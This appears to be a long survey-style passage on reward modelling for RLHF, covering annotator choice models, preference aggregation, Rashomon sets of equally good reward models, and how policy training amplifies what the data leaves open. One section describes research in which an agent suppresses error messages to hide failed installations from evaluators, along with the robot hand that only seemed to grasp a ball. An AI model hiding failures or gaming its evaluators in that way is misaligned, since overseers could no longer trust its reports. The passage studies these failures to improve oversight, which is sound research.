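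A developer can also try to make the assumption true by changing how annotators choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with the same kind of game:

| What the researchers changed | Aim: judge by outcome | Aim: judge by decision |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed each clip's total reward or regret | Moved closer | Moved closer |
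| Taught people the rule | Moved closer | Moved closer |
| Taught people the rule, then switched to a new game | Moved closer | No real change |
| Reworded the question | Moved closer | No significant change |

The researchers reworded the question "Which path do you prefer?" as "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The display requires a known reward function, so developers could use only the other methods in practice. The tests of those methods had only nine or ten people in each group. Most of the changes also improved the reward functions that the researchers then learned, although teaching people to judge by outcome made the learned reward functions worse in the original game. In a version of the game with random events, a question written to encourage one rule moved people significantly towards a different one.

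Participants in these experiments knew what everything was worth before they compared anything, so the results show that people can learn to apply a rule to values they are given. Annotators of real answers bring their own values, and training them to judge in a certain way might also change which values they express. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the different rules mostly coincide when annotators compare single answers, so the choice of rule matters less for ordinary chatbot data. It matters more when annotators compare long runs of an agent's work.

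### What people see

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models an annotator who sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and chooses according to the expected return under that belief. In the paper's main example, an agent installs software while the annotator reads a log. The agent can run the installation normally or with a setting that suppresses error messages. When the installation succeeds, the log looks the same either way.

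Suppose that an annotator who sees a successful log thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent suppressed errors. The annotator's choices then depend only on the average of the two possible returns. If that average is 5, all of these fit:

| Return of a normal success | Return of a success with errors suppressed | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |
| −95 | 105 | 5 |

All three predict the same choices in every comparison of logs. A policy trained on the third would learn to suppress errors every time.

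Lang and colleagues prove that, in general, the choices determine the return function only up to a constant and a linear subspace, which they call the ambiguity. This holds even if a developer knows the annotator's beliefs exactly and has unlimited comparisons. The subspace contains every change to the returns that some reward function can produce and that averages to zero under the annotator's beliefs for every possible observation. In the example, one such change is to add any number to the return of a suppressed success and subtract it from the return of a normal one. Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity can change which policy is best.

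Standard training makes things worse by treating the annotator's choice as a judgement of what really happened, so it finds the policy whose work looks best. An annotator who sees no message about an installation might assume that the agent never attempted it, and so prefer a hidden failure to a visible one. Lang and colleagues consider cases where each course of events always produces the same observation. They prove that if this kind of training ranks a policy that isn't truly best above one that is, the favoured policy makes annotators overestimate its work more than the better policy would, gives up real value so that they underestimate its work less, or does both. For example, an agent might give up value by filling the log with details that nobody wants, to prove that it did the job.

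Modelling the annotator's beliefs helps in some cases. The paper tested four settings with simulated annotators whose beliefs the learning method knew. Standard training never found the best policy, while the method that used the beliefs found it in three settings. In one of those three, ambiguity remained according to the theory, and the researchers attributed the success to luck. In the two settings about unwanted detail in the log, there was no ambiguity and the method recovered the right returns. The researchers also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the annotator's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the returns. But those beliefs are hard even to approximate, because no annotator has a probability for every possible history of a computer.

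Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest modelling evaluators' beliefs about a smaller number of features. Their example is a well-known case in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp. A developer who knew that the evaluators believed they saw a grasp could attribute their approval to grasping rather than hovering. If the return is a sum of features, each multiplied by its value, the feedback determines the return whenever the evaluators' beliefs vary in all the directions in which the features can vary.

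If annotators judge accuracy by length, adding pairs in which the two vary independently won't fix the dataset in which accurate answers were always longer. The annotators' beliefs about accuracy and length will still rise and fall together, so their choices will still determine only a + b. The developer has to change what annotators can find out, for instance by giving them more time or a reliable source to check against.

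Developers don't have a list of the features annotators use. Lang and Forré show that they don't need an exact list if they have a richer set of features that can be translated linearly into the annotators' own, in a way that matches the annotators' beliefs. They propose looking for such a set inside large pretrained models, because other researchers have already found linear translations from the internal states of language models to concepts people recognise. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test the proposal. The proposal would also require a good estimate of what a particular annotator believed about a particular answer, which is hardest to get when the annotator was fooled.

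### Whose choice it is

A preference dataset usually combines the choices of many people, and the reward model's input doesn't include who made each choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the choices but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity, the standard they were applying, or even their mood. The model has to combine choices across all of these, and few developers have knowingly chosen the rule it uses.

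Suppose that 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Nobody makes mistakes. Each row of this table gives the share of annotators who prefer one answer to each of the others:

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The last column is the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if annotators compare all pairs equally often, a Bradley–Terry reward model with unlimited data ranks the answers by their Borda counts. This is because the loss is lowest when each answer's average predicted win rate equals its actual one, and answers with higher scores always have higher average predicted win rates. The model therefore ranks B first. The fitted scores are about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C, so the model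 predicts that 58% of annotators prefer B to A, although 60% actually prefer A to B.

Now suppose that annotators compare only A with B and A with C, so the theorem no longer applies. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its score is higher than each of theirs by log(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41. A therefore wins, and B and C get equal scores, although every annotator prefers B to C.

The people, their values and their answers to any given question are the same in both cases. The winner changes because the developer asked about different pairs. A model that predicted all three percentages correctly would avoid the first error, but it still wouldn't show whether the group wants A or B. A beats every other option head-to-head, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of work on learned voting rules, lists passing over such an option as a known failure of the Borda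 count. But 40% of people like A least, and nobody likes B least.

Neither rule accounts for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college, where most users giving feedback are well off and prefer not to read about grants for poorer students. If 80% of users lose 1 point of value when an answer includes this information and 20% gain 10, including it adds an average of 1.2 points per user, but 80% of the choices go against it.

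Annotators who know how the data is used could also gain by lying. If the 60% who rank A, B, C claimed to rank A, C, B, only 40% would appear to prefer B to C. The Borda counts would then be 60% for A, 40% for B and 50% for C, so A, the majority's favourite, would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues use results from voting theory to show that incentives like this arise generally when a reward model combines several people's choices.

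For some groups of people, no set of scores fits their preferences. Suppose that three equal groups rank the answers as follows: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each of these preferences requires a score gap of 0.69, so A would have to score 2.08 higher than itself. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that a more capable reward model can make this problem worse, because the conflict appears only when the model can tell all three answers apart. In the paper's experiments on synthetic data and three real preference datasets, total error was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size.

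Annotators often do disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual judgements behind two public datasets in which several people had judged each pair. Leaving out pairs where people had at most slight preferences, they found that annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the pairs in one dataset, MultiPref, and 24% in the other, HelpSteer2. Three of the researchers then labelled the causes in 50 divided pairs from each dataset, allowing several causes per pair:

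| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| How long or detailed the answer should be | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable meaning | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

The samples are small and the three researchers agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages aren't very reliable. But most of the causes are differences in what people want, which more careful annotation wouldn't remove.

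Reward models' scores barely reflected these divisions. Zhang and colleagues trained one model on the majority's choices in MultiPref. On average, it gave the higher-scoring answer a 79% chance of winning in pairs where annotators agreed and 80% in pairs where they were divided. Training on every individual judgement lowered both figures to about two-thirds, but they remained almost equal. A developer therefore can't find the divided pairs by looking for small gaps between the two answers' scores.

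One response is to give each answer a range of possible scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues did this with Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. Their model identified the cases where the two standards conflict without any data on which standard each annotator had used. When they made it penalise answers with a wide range of scores, it much less often gave the higher rank to answers that complied with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to do something it should refuse. Zhang and colleagues also found that modelling a range of scores made it easier to detect pairs of answers that annotators disagreed about.

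In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), Halpern, Micha and colleagues went further and proposed training a panel of reward models, each with its own weight. The panel is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the weighted share of models that prefer one answer matches the share of annotators who do. In the example with three answers, a panel that gives 60% of the weight to a model ranking them A, B, C and 40% to one ranking them B, C, A would reproduce all the percentages exactly. The developer can train a separate policy on each model, then let users choose between the policies, show several answers side by side, or pick a policy at random in proportion to its weight.

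Finding a perfectly calibrated panel of reward models is computationally intractable in general, but Halpern and colleagues prove that a small panel can be nearly calibrated. The number of models needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the average squared difference between the share of models and the share of annotators that prefer a given response. The panels they trained matched the annotators' shares better than any single reward model that always picks one of the two responses could.

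A calibrated panel still might not represent the real groups of people. Suppose that annotators split evenly on all three pairs of options A, B and C. Half of them may rank the options A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, which makes B everyone's second choice. Or half may rank them B, C, A and the other half A, C, B, which makes C everyone's second choice. The pairwise shares are the same in both cases, so a developer can't use them to tell whether B or C is the better compromise. Halpern and colleagues accept this limit and aim only to match the shares. Knowing which choices came from the same person would help, but many datasets leave that out.

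The members of such a panel are meant to disagree about judged pairs on which the annotators disagreed, whereas the members of a Rashomon set disagree where the recorded judgements leave the answer open. A developer who sees two reward models disagree needs to know which is happening, because collecting more comparisons can help with the second kind of disagreement but may do nothing for the first.

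### Whether there was a preference

An even split can also mean that nobody had a view. Annotators have to choose something, and survey researchers have known for decades that people will answer questions they have no opinion about. In 1964 Philip Converse found that many people gave answers that looked random when asked the same political question months apart. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some of the judgements in preference datasets are like this, especially on the abstract or value-laden questions that developers increasingly ask. They say developers should check whether they have collected real preferences before working out how to combine them.

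They distinguish four kinds of response:

- **Non-attitudes** come from people with no preference, such as an annotator who gives wildly different ratings to the same routine greeting.
- **Constructed preferences** are ones that people form on the spot. They depend on details such as whether a treatment has "90% survival" or "10% mortality", and carry some information about values.
- **Measurement artefacts** come from the way the question works. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, so they answer different questions.
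- **Genuine preferences** stay much the same when the question comes up again or in other words.

A reward model gives answers A and B equal scores if half of the annotators choose each, whether everyone finds them equally good, two camps feel strongly in opposite directions, or everyone is clicking at random. Asking the same people again would reveal the two camps, because their members would repeat their choices. It wouldn't separate people who find the answers equally good from people who have no view, since both would keep changing their choices. An option to say "no preference" or "I don't know" might separate them. Researchers who followed Converse found that survey answers change substantially when people have such an option.

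Ghafouri and colleagues measured how consistent annotators were in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. The inconsistent annotators' answers leaned in a particular direction, so they did not cancel out as random answers might. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

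Those are large effects, but they don't show that the remaining judgements are genuine preferences. Removing annotators also changes whose values the data represents. If people from one background tend to answer less consistently, perhaps because the instructions suit them less, the filter removes some real preferences along with the noise. The verdicts on harm also concern a contested quality, and answers about such qualities are the most likely to be unstable. Ghafouri and colleagues expect stable preferences in many ordinary comparisons, particularly when one answer is clearly better. They would also keep some wavering judgements, and accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth learning from.

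One proposed remedy is to build consistency checks into the data. Developers would repeat some items in later sessions, reword others, randomise the order of answers, and give less weight to inconsistent responses. These checks catch people who answer at random or react to wording, but consistency is only indirect evidence of what someone values. For example, annotators who value accuracy but take length as a sign of it will consistently choose the longer answer and pass the checks.

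## Measuring the set of equally good reward models

Even if annotators' choices express what they value, a developer still needs to know how many comparisons the dataset leaves open, and which ones. The usual starting point is the Rashomon set of near-best models. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define it relative to a reference model f₀:

R(ε) = every model f in the class F with L(f) ≤ L(f₀) + ε

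Here L is the average loss and ε is the tolerance. The reference is usually the model with the lowest loss, but it can be any benchmark, such as a flowchart that an emergency room already uses. Fisher and colleagues distinguish a population set, based on the expected loss over all possible cases, from an empirical set, based on the loss on the available data. A developer can only work with the empirical set, and has to choose ε so that this set is informative about the population set.

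### How much worse is still equally good

A tolerance of zero is usually too strict. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) points out that a model with slightly more errors on the training data may make fewer in deployment, so a small difference is no reason to rule it out. The paper recommends a tolerance ε large enough that the set probably includes the model that would do best in deployment. Confidence intervals are one way to choose ε.

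For example, in the dataset where accurate answers were always longer, the preference comparisons constrain only a + b, the sum of the weights on accuracy and length. In the standard likelihood test, a value of a + b lies inside the 95% confidence interval if the total loss over the dataset is within 1.92 of its minimum. Dividing 1.92 by the 1,000 comparisons gives ε ≈ 0.0019. Near the minimum, the average loss rises by about 0.098 × (a + b − 1)², so the set contains every pair of weights whose sum is within about 0.14 of 1.

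| Comparisons | ε | Range of a + b | Chance of choosing the longer, more accurate answer | Chance of choosing a shorter, more accurate answer over a longer, less accurate one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0019 | 0.86 to 1.14 | 70% to 76% | 0% to 100% |
| 100,000 | 0.000019 | 0.986 to 1.014 | 72.8% to 73.4% | 0% to 100% |

A hundred times more data makes the interval for a + b ten times narrower but leaves the interval for a − b unchanged. This suggests a way to tell whether a comparison is open because the developer has too little data or because the data doesn't cover it. If the comparison stays open when the developer shrinks ε a hundredfold, more pairs of the same kind are unlikely to settle it.

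The likelihood calculation works well for two weights, but a neural network can fit its training data so closely that training loss is not very informative. Researchers therefore usually compare networks on held-out cases, and the number of cases limits how small a difference they can detect. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, calculated these limits for networks that classify medical images, by checking whether the confidence intervals for two networks' error rates overlapped. With 156 test images of breast ultrasound, they couldn't distinguish an error rate of 7.1% from one of 17%. With 3,421 test images of blood cells, they could distinguish 0.7% from 1.4%.

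Overlapping intervals are a lenient standard, by which all but two of the 1,000 networks in the researchers' main experiments were as good as the best of their kind. They also used McNemar's test, which compares two networks using only the images that exactly one of them classifies correctly. By this stricter test, only 12% of the alternatives for one architecture on abdominal scans matched the best network on the test images. That figure is probably too low, because the network that scores best out of fifty on a given test set does so partly by luck. A developer can also use McNemar's test on reward models, because they all score the same held-out pairs.

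The set also depends on the performance measure used to define it. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) compared sets of models that were nearly optimal in loss, in ranking cases by risk, or in calibration, and found that the amount of disagreement within a set differed considerably by measure. Developers train reward models on loss but often report accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen answer scores higher. In the example, all weights with a + b above zero are 73% accurate. A set defined by accuracy therefore includes weights of (60, 40), which imply that annotators almost never choose the shorter, less accurate answer, even though 27% do.

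### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Marx and colleagues propose two measures of how much a set's members disagree. Both start from a baseline model f₀ and a list of n cases, and count contradictions:

ambiguity = (1/n) × the number of cases on which at least one model in the set contradicts f₀

discrepancy = (1/n) × the largest number of cases on which any single model in the set contradicts f₀

Ambiguity is never smaller than discrepancy, because different models may contradict the baseline on different cases. In one of the paper's examples, four linear classifiers each get 25 of 100 points wrong, the fewest any linear classifier can. Every point gets conflicting predictions from some of the four, so ambiguity is 100%, but any two differ on only 50 points, so discrepancy is 50%. On COMPAS, a widely studied dataset about whether US defendants reoffend, a model only 1% less accurate than the best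 one changed the predictions for over 17% of people. For 44% of people, the prediction changed under at least one model that close to the best.

For reward models, a case is a pair of answers to the same prompt, and the prediction is which ranks higher. Comparing raw scores would be misleading because adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change their ranking. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change any ranking either, and a developer can cancel its effect on policy training by multiplying β by that number.

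Suppose that the baseline has weights (0.6, 0.4) and that the developer measures ambiguity and discrepancy on ten test pairs:

| Difference in (accuracy, length) | Test pairs | Baseline gap | Models that reverse the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 6 | 1.0 | None in the set |
| (1, −1) | 3 | 0.2 | Those with b greater than a |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.4 | Those with b below zero |

For each of the last four pairs, at least one model in the set reverses the ranking, so ambiguity is 40%. No single model can reverse all four, because that would require b below zero and a below b. Their sum would then be negative, and the model would no longer fit the data. One model can reverse at most three pairs, those in the middle row, so discrepancy is 30%. The data therefore leaves four of the ten rankings open, but replacing the baseline with another equally good model would change at most three.

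These percentages depend on the test pairs as much as on the dataset. If the developer had held back ten of the recorded pairs for testing, all ten would have had differences of (1, 1), and both measures would have been zero. Measuring ambiguity for a reward model therefore requires pairs unlike those in the training data, although nobody needs to label them.

An average can also hide where the conflicts are. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* found that ambiguity in predictions of rearrest was 39% for African Americans, 49% for white people and 98% for Hispanic people. A developer could similarly break down a reward model's ambiguity by type of prompt.

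### When the size of the disagreement matters

Ambiguity counts a change from 51% to 49% as a contradiction, but not a change from 51% to 99%. One alternative is to report the range of probabilities that models in the set give to each case, as in the last two columns of the first table. Another is to report Rashomon capacity, which Hsu and Calmon introduced in 2022. *CASHomon Sets* (Ewald, Binder and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a measure of how far predictions spread across a set.

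Capacity is a concept from information theory. If somebody secretly picks a model from the set and draws a choice between A and B with the probability that model predicts, the capacity is the most information, in bits, that the choice can carry about which model was picked. If all the models predict the same probability, the choice carries no information about the model, and the capacity is zero. If one model gives A probability 1 and another gives B probability 1, the choice shows which of the two was picked, and the capacity is 1 bit.

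With 100,000 comparisons, the capacity for a recorded pair in the running example is practically zero. For the pair with the short accurate answer and the long inaccurate one, it approaches 1 bit, because the predictions range from 0% to 100%. If the developer assumes that neither weight can be negative, the predictions range only from 27% to 73%, and the capacity falls to about 0.16 bits. The models still rank the two answers differently, but none gives either answer more than a 73% chance of being preferred.

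### What accuracy guarantees

Marx and colleagues prove that accuracy limits discrepancy:

discrepancy ≤ 2 × (the baseline's error rate) + ε

If two models disagree on a case with two possible labels, one of them must be wrong, so their disagreement rate can't exceed the sum of their error rates. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) proves a related limit on average disagreement. In a large group of models with an average error rate of 30%, for example, two models picked at random disagree on at most about 42% of cases.

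Preference data weakens both guarantees. Part of a reward model's error rate comes from annotators disagreeing with one another, and no model can remove that part. In the running example, the error rate on recorded pairs is 27%, so the theorem allows a discrepancy of up to 54%, but the true discrepancy on those pairs is zero. A high error rate therefore doesn't show that reward models disagree. Both guarantees also apply only to cases like those on which the errors were counted, so a low error rate doesn't show that the models agree on new answers.

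### Ways to explore the set

Nobody can list every model in the Rashomon set of a neural network. Singh and Castillo sort the methods for studying Rashomon sets into enumeration, sampling and search.

Enumeration works for small decision trees, which classify a case through a short series of yes-or-no questions. Even this takes a lot of computation, since there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possible trees with up to four levels of questions about twenty features. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) made it much faster in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*. Starting with the first question, their algorithm quickly estimates how low the loss could be after each possible split, and drops the split if the estimate exceeds the permitted loss. Every tree it returns is within the permitted loss, but a poor estimate can make it miss some that qualify. On the 22 datasets where they compared it with exact enumeration,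 it found at least 98% of the trees on average. On one dataset with 472 features, it took 35 seconds, while an exact method took 34 hours.

For neural networks, the most common method is to retrain the model repeatedly, with new random numbers or a different sample of the data, and keep each version whose performance is within the tolerance. Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato (2026), in *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning*, mention dropout as an alternative, which creates variants by randomly removing some of the network's neurons. Both methods produce a sample, which can only underestimate ambiguity because adding a model can reveal a contradiction but can't remove one.

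A developer can search for a contradicting model instead of waiting for one to turn up. For each case, Marx and colleagues look for the most accurate linear classifier that contradicts the baseline on that case. If its error rate is within the tolerance, the case is ambiguous; otherwise, no model in the set contradicts the baseline there. They use integer programming, an exhaustive but efficient search that can prove no better classifier exists.

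The same search is easier for a reward model that is a weighted sum of fixed features, because the Bradley–Terry loss then has no misleading local minima. In the running example, a developer who requires the long inaccurate answer to win can find weights of (0.4, 0.6), which fit the data as well as the baseline, so that comparison is open. Requiring a recorded pair to reverse forces a + b to zero or below, which raises the lowest possible loss from 0.58 to 0.69, far outside the tolerance. With a neural network, a successful search still proves that a comparison is open, but a failed search is only weak evidence that it is settled, because the search may have stopped at a local minimum.

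### How many models are enough

*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) checked retraining against a complete enumeration of the Rashomon set. On a simplified version of COMPAS, the set contained more than 2 million decision trees and had an ambiguity of 52%. A sample of only 500 retrained trees had an ambiguity of 48%.

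This seems to conflict with earlier results that Heile and colleagues cite, in which retraining on resampled data missed many members of the set. But a developer doesn't need every tree to measure ambiguity. Many trees make the same predictions, so a small sample can leave out nearly all of them and still reveal most of the contested cases.

The cases that a small sample misses are those on which dissent is rare. Suppose that a share q of the models that training produces rank a pair one way and the rest rank it the other way. An ensemble of k independently trained models then contains both rankings with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ − qᵏ:

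| Share of dissenting models | 5 models | 50 models | 500 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 10% | 41% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 5% | 39% | 99% |

An ensemble of five therefore usually finds pairs on which models split evenly but often misses those with a more lopsided split. For this reason, Frohnapfel and colleagues report a conflict ratio for each case, the share of models on the less popular side. They warn that a ratio of zero may only mean that the sample wasn't varied enough.

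Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, chose pools of 100 neural networks after checking how stable their estimates were. The estimated share of networks within the tolerance typically varied by about 10 percentage points in pools of 10 and about 3 in pools of 100. This is evidence about the size of the set, not directly about ambiguity. They say that 100 networks may not be enough in other settings.

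### Which randomness to vary

Apicella and colleagues also trained networks on three tabular and two image datasets, changing only the starting weights, only the order of the training examples, or only the neurons that dropout removed. On the tabular data, new starting weights usually gave the fewest networks within the tolerance but the most disagreement among them. The number of good models that retraining finds is therefore a poor guide to how much they disagree. Changing everything at once gave much the same result as changing the starting weights alone. The source of randomness mattered less on images, where ambiguity reached about 50% on the harder dataset and mostly stayed below 20% on the easier one.

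Frohnapfel and colleagues found that varying the training data revealed the most disagreement among equally good models. In one test, they generated points and labeled half of them at random, so good models should split evenly on that half. They trained 10,000 decision trees on the same 8,000 points, varying only the settings and random seeds, and the trees agreed far too often. When they trained each tree on its own random sample of those points, 200 trees were enough to come close to the right level of disagreement. Resampling also revealed more disagreement when models used census records to predict whether someone has a job.

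The two studies used different kinds of model, but the running example suggests another reason to vary both. Suppose a developer trains the two weights by gradient descent, starting near zero. Accuracy and length differ by the same amount in every recorded pair, so each step changes a and b equally, and a − b keeps its random starting value. The weights end up near (0.5, 0.5), with b slightly larger in about half of the runs. Those runs reverse the three test pairs with differences of (1, −1). No run ends with a negative b, so none reverses the (0, 1) pair. The developer therefore measures an ambiguity of 30%, when the true figure is 40%.

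Resampling the comparisons would not help, because every sample contains the same kind of pair. It would change a + b slightly and leave a − b unchanged, so runs that started from the same weights would agree on all ten test pairs. Resampling shows which predictions depend on which comparisons were sampled. Varying the starting weights can show which predictions the data doesn't determine at all.

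The experiment by Lockfisch and colleagues is the closest of these to reward modelling. They took networks already trained on a large collection of ordinary photographs, gave each a new final layer with random weights, and trained the whole network on medical images. Developers build reward models in much the same way, by adding a new scoring layer to a language model. The networks in each group of 50 differed only in the starting weights of the final layer, yet they disagreed on 1.2% to 50% of test images, depending on the dataset and architecture. On chest X-rays, they also agreed on some wrong answers, and comparing the networks would not reveal these shared errors.

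### Larger models and other model classes

A larger class of models adds new models to the Rashomon set, some of which may disagree with the old ones. But if the larger class also contains a better model, the permitted loss falls, and some of the old models drop out.

Lockfisch and colleagues tested this by comparing a network with 5.3 million parameters to a related one with 19.5 million, training 50 copies of each on five datasets:

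| Dataset | Accuracy, smaller network | Accuracy, larger network | Change in share of images on which all copies agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 99.0% | 99.1% | −0.6 points |
| Abdominal scans | 95.2% | 95.9% | −0.6 points |
| Retinal scans | 86.7% | 91.1% | +9.9 points |
| Chest X-rays | 83.0% | 82.8% | +0.1 points |
| Breast ultrasound | 84.7% | 89.1% | +12.8 points |

Agreement rose substantially only where accuracy did. The ultrasound result rests on 156 images, so the 12.8-point figure amounts to about 20 images, but the retinal test had 1,000. Black and colleagues had predicted that more complex models would disagree more. Lockfisch and colleagues suggest that size matters little once networks have more parameters than training examples, unless it improves accuracy. The large networks also disagreed on some images that all the small ones had classified correctly.

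Ewald and colleagues widened the class further, to a mixed set of decision trees, neural networks, linear models and others, and kept every model whose loss was at most 5% above the best. On most of their datasets, a set made only of small decision trees had a higher Rashomon capacity than the mixed set, but its models also predicted worse. On COMPAS, the mixed set predicted better and had a higher capacity. Disagreement in a set of mediocre models may therefore come more from the models than from the data. Agreement within one class may also disappear once the set includes other good classes.

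Restricting the class of models can reduce disagreement. Singh and Castillo studied a tool that prisons in Catalonia use to assess the risk of reoffending. They built 78 simple scoring rules that performed about equally well but weighted the same facts quite differently. Two rules picked at random agreed about 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of people. They suggest this is partly because they required every adverse fact to raise the risk score or leave it unchanged. In the running example, the same restriction prevents b from being negative, so no model reverses the (0, 1) pair and ambiguity falls from 40% to 30%. This is only an improvement if the restriction is true, and annotators may well prefer the shorter of two equally accurate answers.

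### What has been tested on reward models

None of these studies trained a reward model. Their definitions and theorems still apply to reward models, since they hold for any model that chooses between two options, but the experimental patterns might not. In separate work, researchers trained reward models with different random seeds and found that models with similar accuracy on familiar pairs can disagree about unfamiliar answers.

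These experiments don't show how much of a reward model's ambiguity a small ensemble captures. Frohnapfel and colleagues could compare an ensemble with a complete list of equally good models because they used trees, but nobody can make that comparison for a neural reward model. A developer could test this on a small scale by training a reward model on a few hand-labelled features and comparing the ensemble with the exact answer from direct search.

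The results on size are even less certain to carry over, because Lockfisch and colleagues tested on images of the same kinds as those in the training data. On such images, a better model lowers the permitted loss and so excludes models whose predictions differ. But if the data has no bearing on a comparison, models that rank it in opposite orders have the same loss, so lowering the permitted loss can't remove the disagreement. A larger reward model might also distinguish features that a smaller one merges, such as confidence and accuracy. If those features always occur together in the recorded pairs, the data leaves more comparisons open for the larger model.

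## How training a policy turns an open question into behaviour

In the dataset where accurate answers were always longer, reward models with weights of (0.6, 0.4), (0, 1) and (2, −1) on accuracy and length fit the comparisons equally well. But policies trained on them behave very differently, because a policy writes new answers and training favours the highest-scoring ones.

The best policy under the KL penalty multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by exp(r(x, y) / β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Because the score is in an exponent, small differences in score can become large differences in probability. With β at 0.2, one extra point of score makes an answer e⁵, or about 148, times as likely relative to the others.

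Suppose accuracy and length are independent in the reference policy's answers, and each follows a standard normal distribution, so one unit is one standard deviation. The recorded pairs, in which the two always rose together, would then have to come from another source, such as an older model. The formula multiplies the normal curve for length, exp(−length² / 2), by exp(b × length / β). The product is the same curve with its centre moved from 0 to b/β. This shift adds ½(b/β)² nats to the KL divergence from the reference policy, where nats are the unit used with natural logarithms.

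| Weights (a, b) | Change in mean length, β = 0.2 | KL cost of that change | Change in mean length, best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4) | +2 | 2 nats | +1.8 |
| (0, 1) | +5 | 12.5 nats | +3.2 |
| (2, −1) | −5 | 12.5 nats | −1.4 |

The reference policy writes an answer more than five standard deviations longer than average about once in 3.5 million attempts. After training on (0, 1), half of the policy's answers are that long, while after training on (2, −1), half are more than five standard deviations shorter than average. The annotators never compared answers that differed only in length, so nothing in the dataset supports either change. If the intended weights are (2, −1), training on (0, 1) raises the average score by 5 points and lowers the true value by 5.

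The last column shows best-of-n selection, which changes no weights in the language model. The reference policy writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The resulting KL divergence from the reference policy is log n − (n − 1)/n nats, or 5.9 for n = 1,000. Only the ratio of a to b matters, because doubling both doesn't change which answer scores highest. Best-of-n can also only choose from answers the reference policy has written, so it moves less far from that policy than training does.

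An open question can also concern ordinary answers. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) describes prompts whose answers fall into two groups that annotators never compare with each other. For example, annotators might compare web-search answers only with other web-search answers, and answers from memory only with other answers from memory. Because no comparison connects the groups, adding a point to the reward of every answer in one group changes no prediction about the recorded comparisons. Suppose that a policy trained on the true reward would search half of the time. With β at 0.2, an extra point for searching raises that share to 99.3%, and an extra point for memory lowers it to 0.7%. The two resulting reward models have the same accuracy on held-out pairs of the kinds annotators compared.

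Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that developers should collect the strength of preferences as well as their direction. In this example, that would help only if annotators rated both groups on a common scale, because knowing how much better one answer is than another when both used search doesn't show whether the policy should have searched.

Real training doesn't reach the exact solution. On one safety task, Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated that no method could gain more than 2.76 points of reward within about 9 nats of divergence. Best-of-n gained 2.72, while the best runs of GRPO and PPO, two common reinforcement learning algorithms, gained 2.12 and 2.08. A real policy might therefore move less than the table suggests for the same divergence, but the reward model would still determine the direction.

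### Small average error, large regret

A reward model looks accurate when its average error is small on answers like those in the data, but policy training samples answers in different proportions. Suppose the reference policy writes one kind of bad answer once in a million attempts, and the reward model scores it 4 instead of 0 but correctly scores every other answer 0. The root-mean-square error over the reference policy's answers is then 0.004 points, and a test set of 10,000 pairs has about a 2% chance of containing such an answer. But with β at 0.2, the formula multiplies the bad answer's weight by e²⁰, about 485 million, so the trained policy writes it 99.8% of the time.

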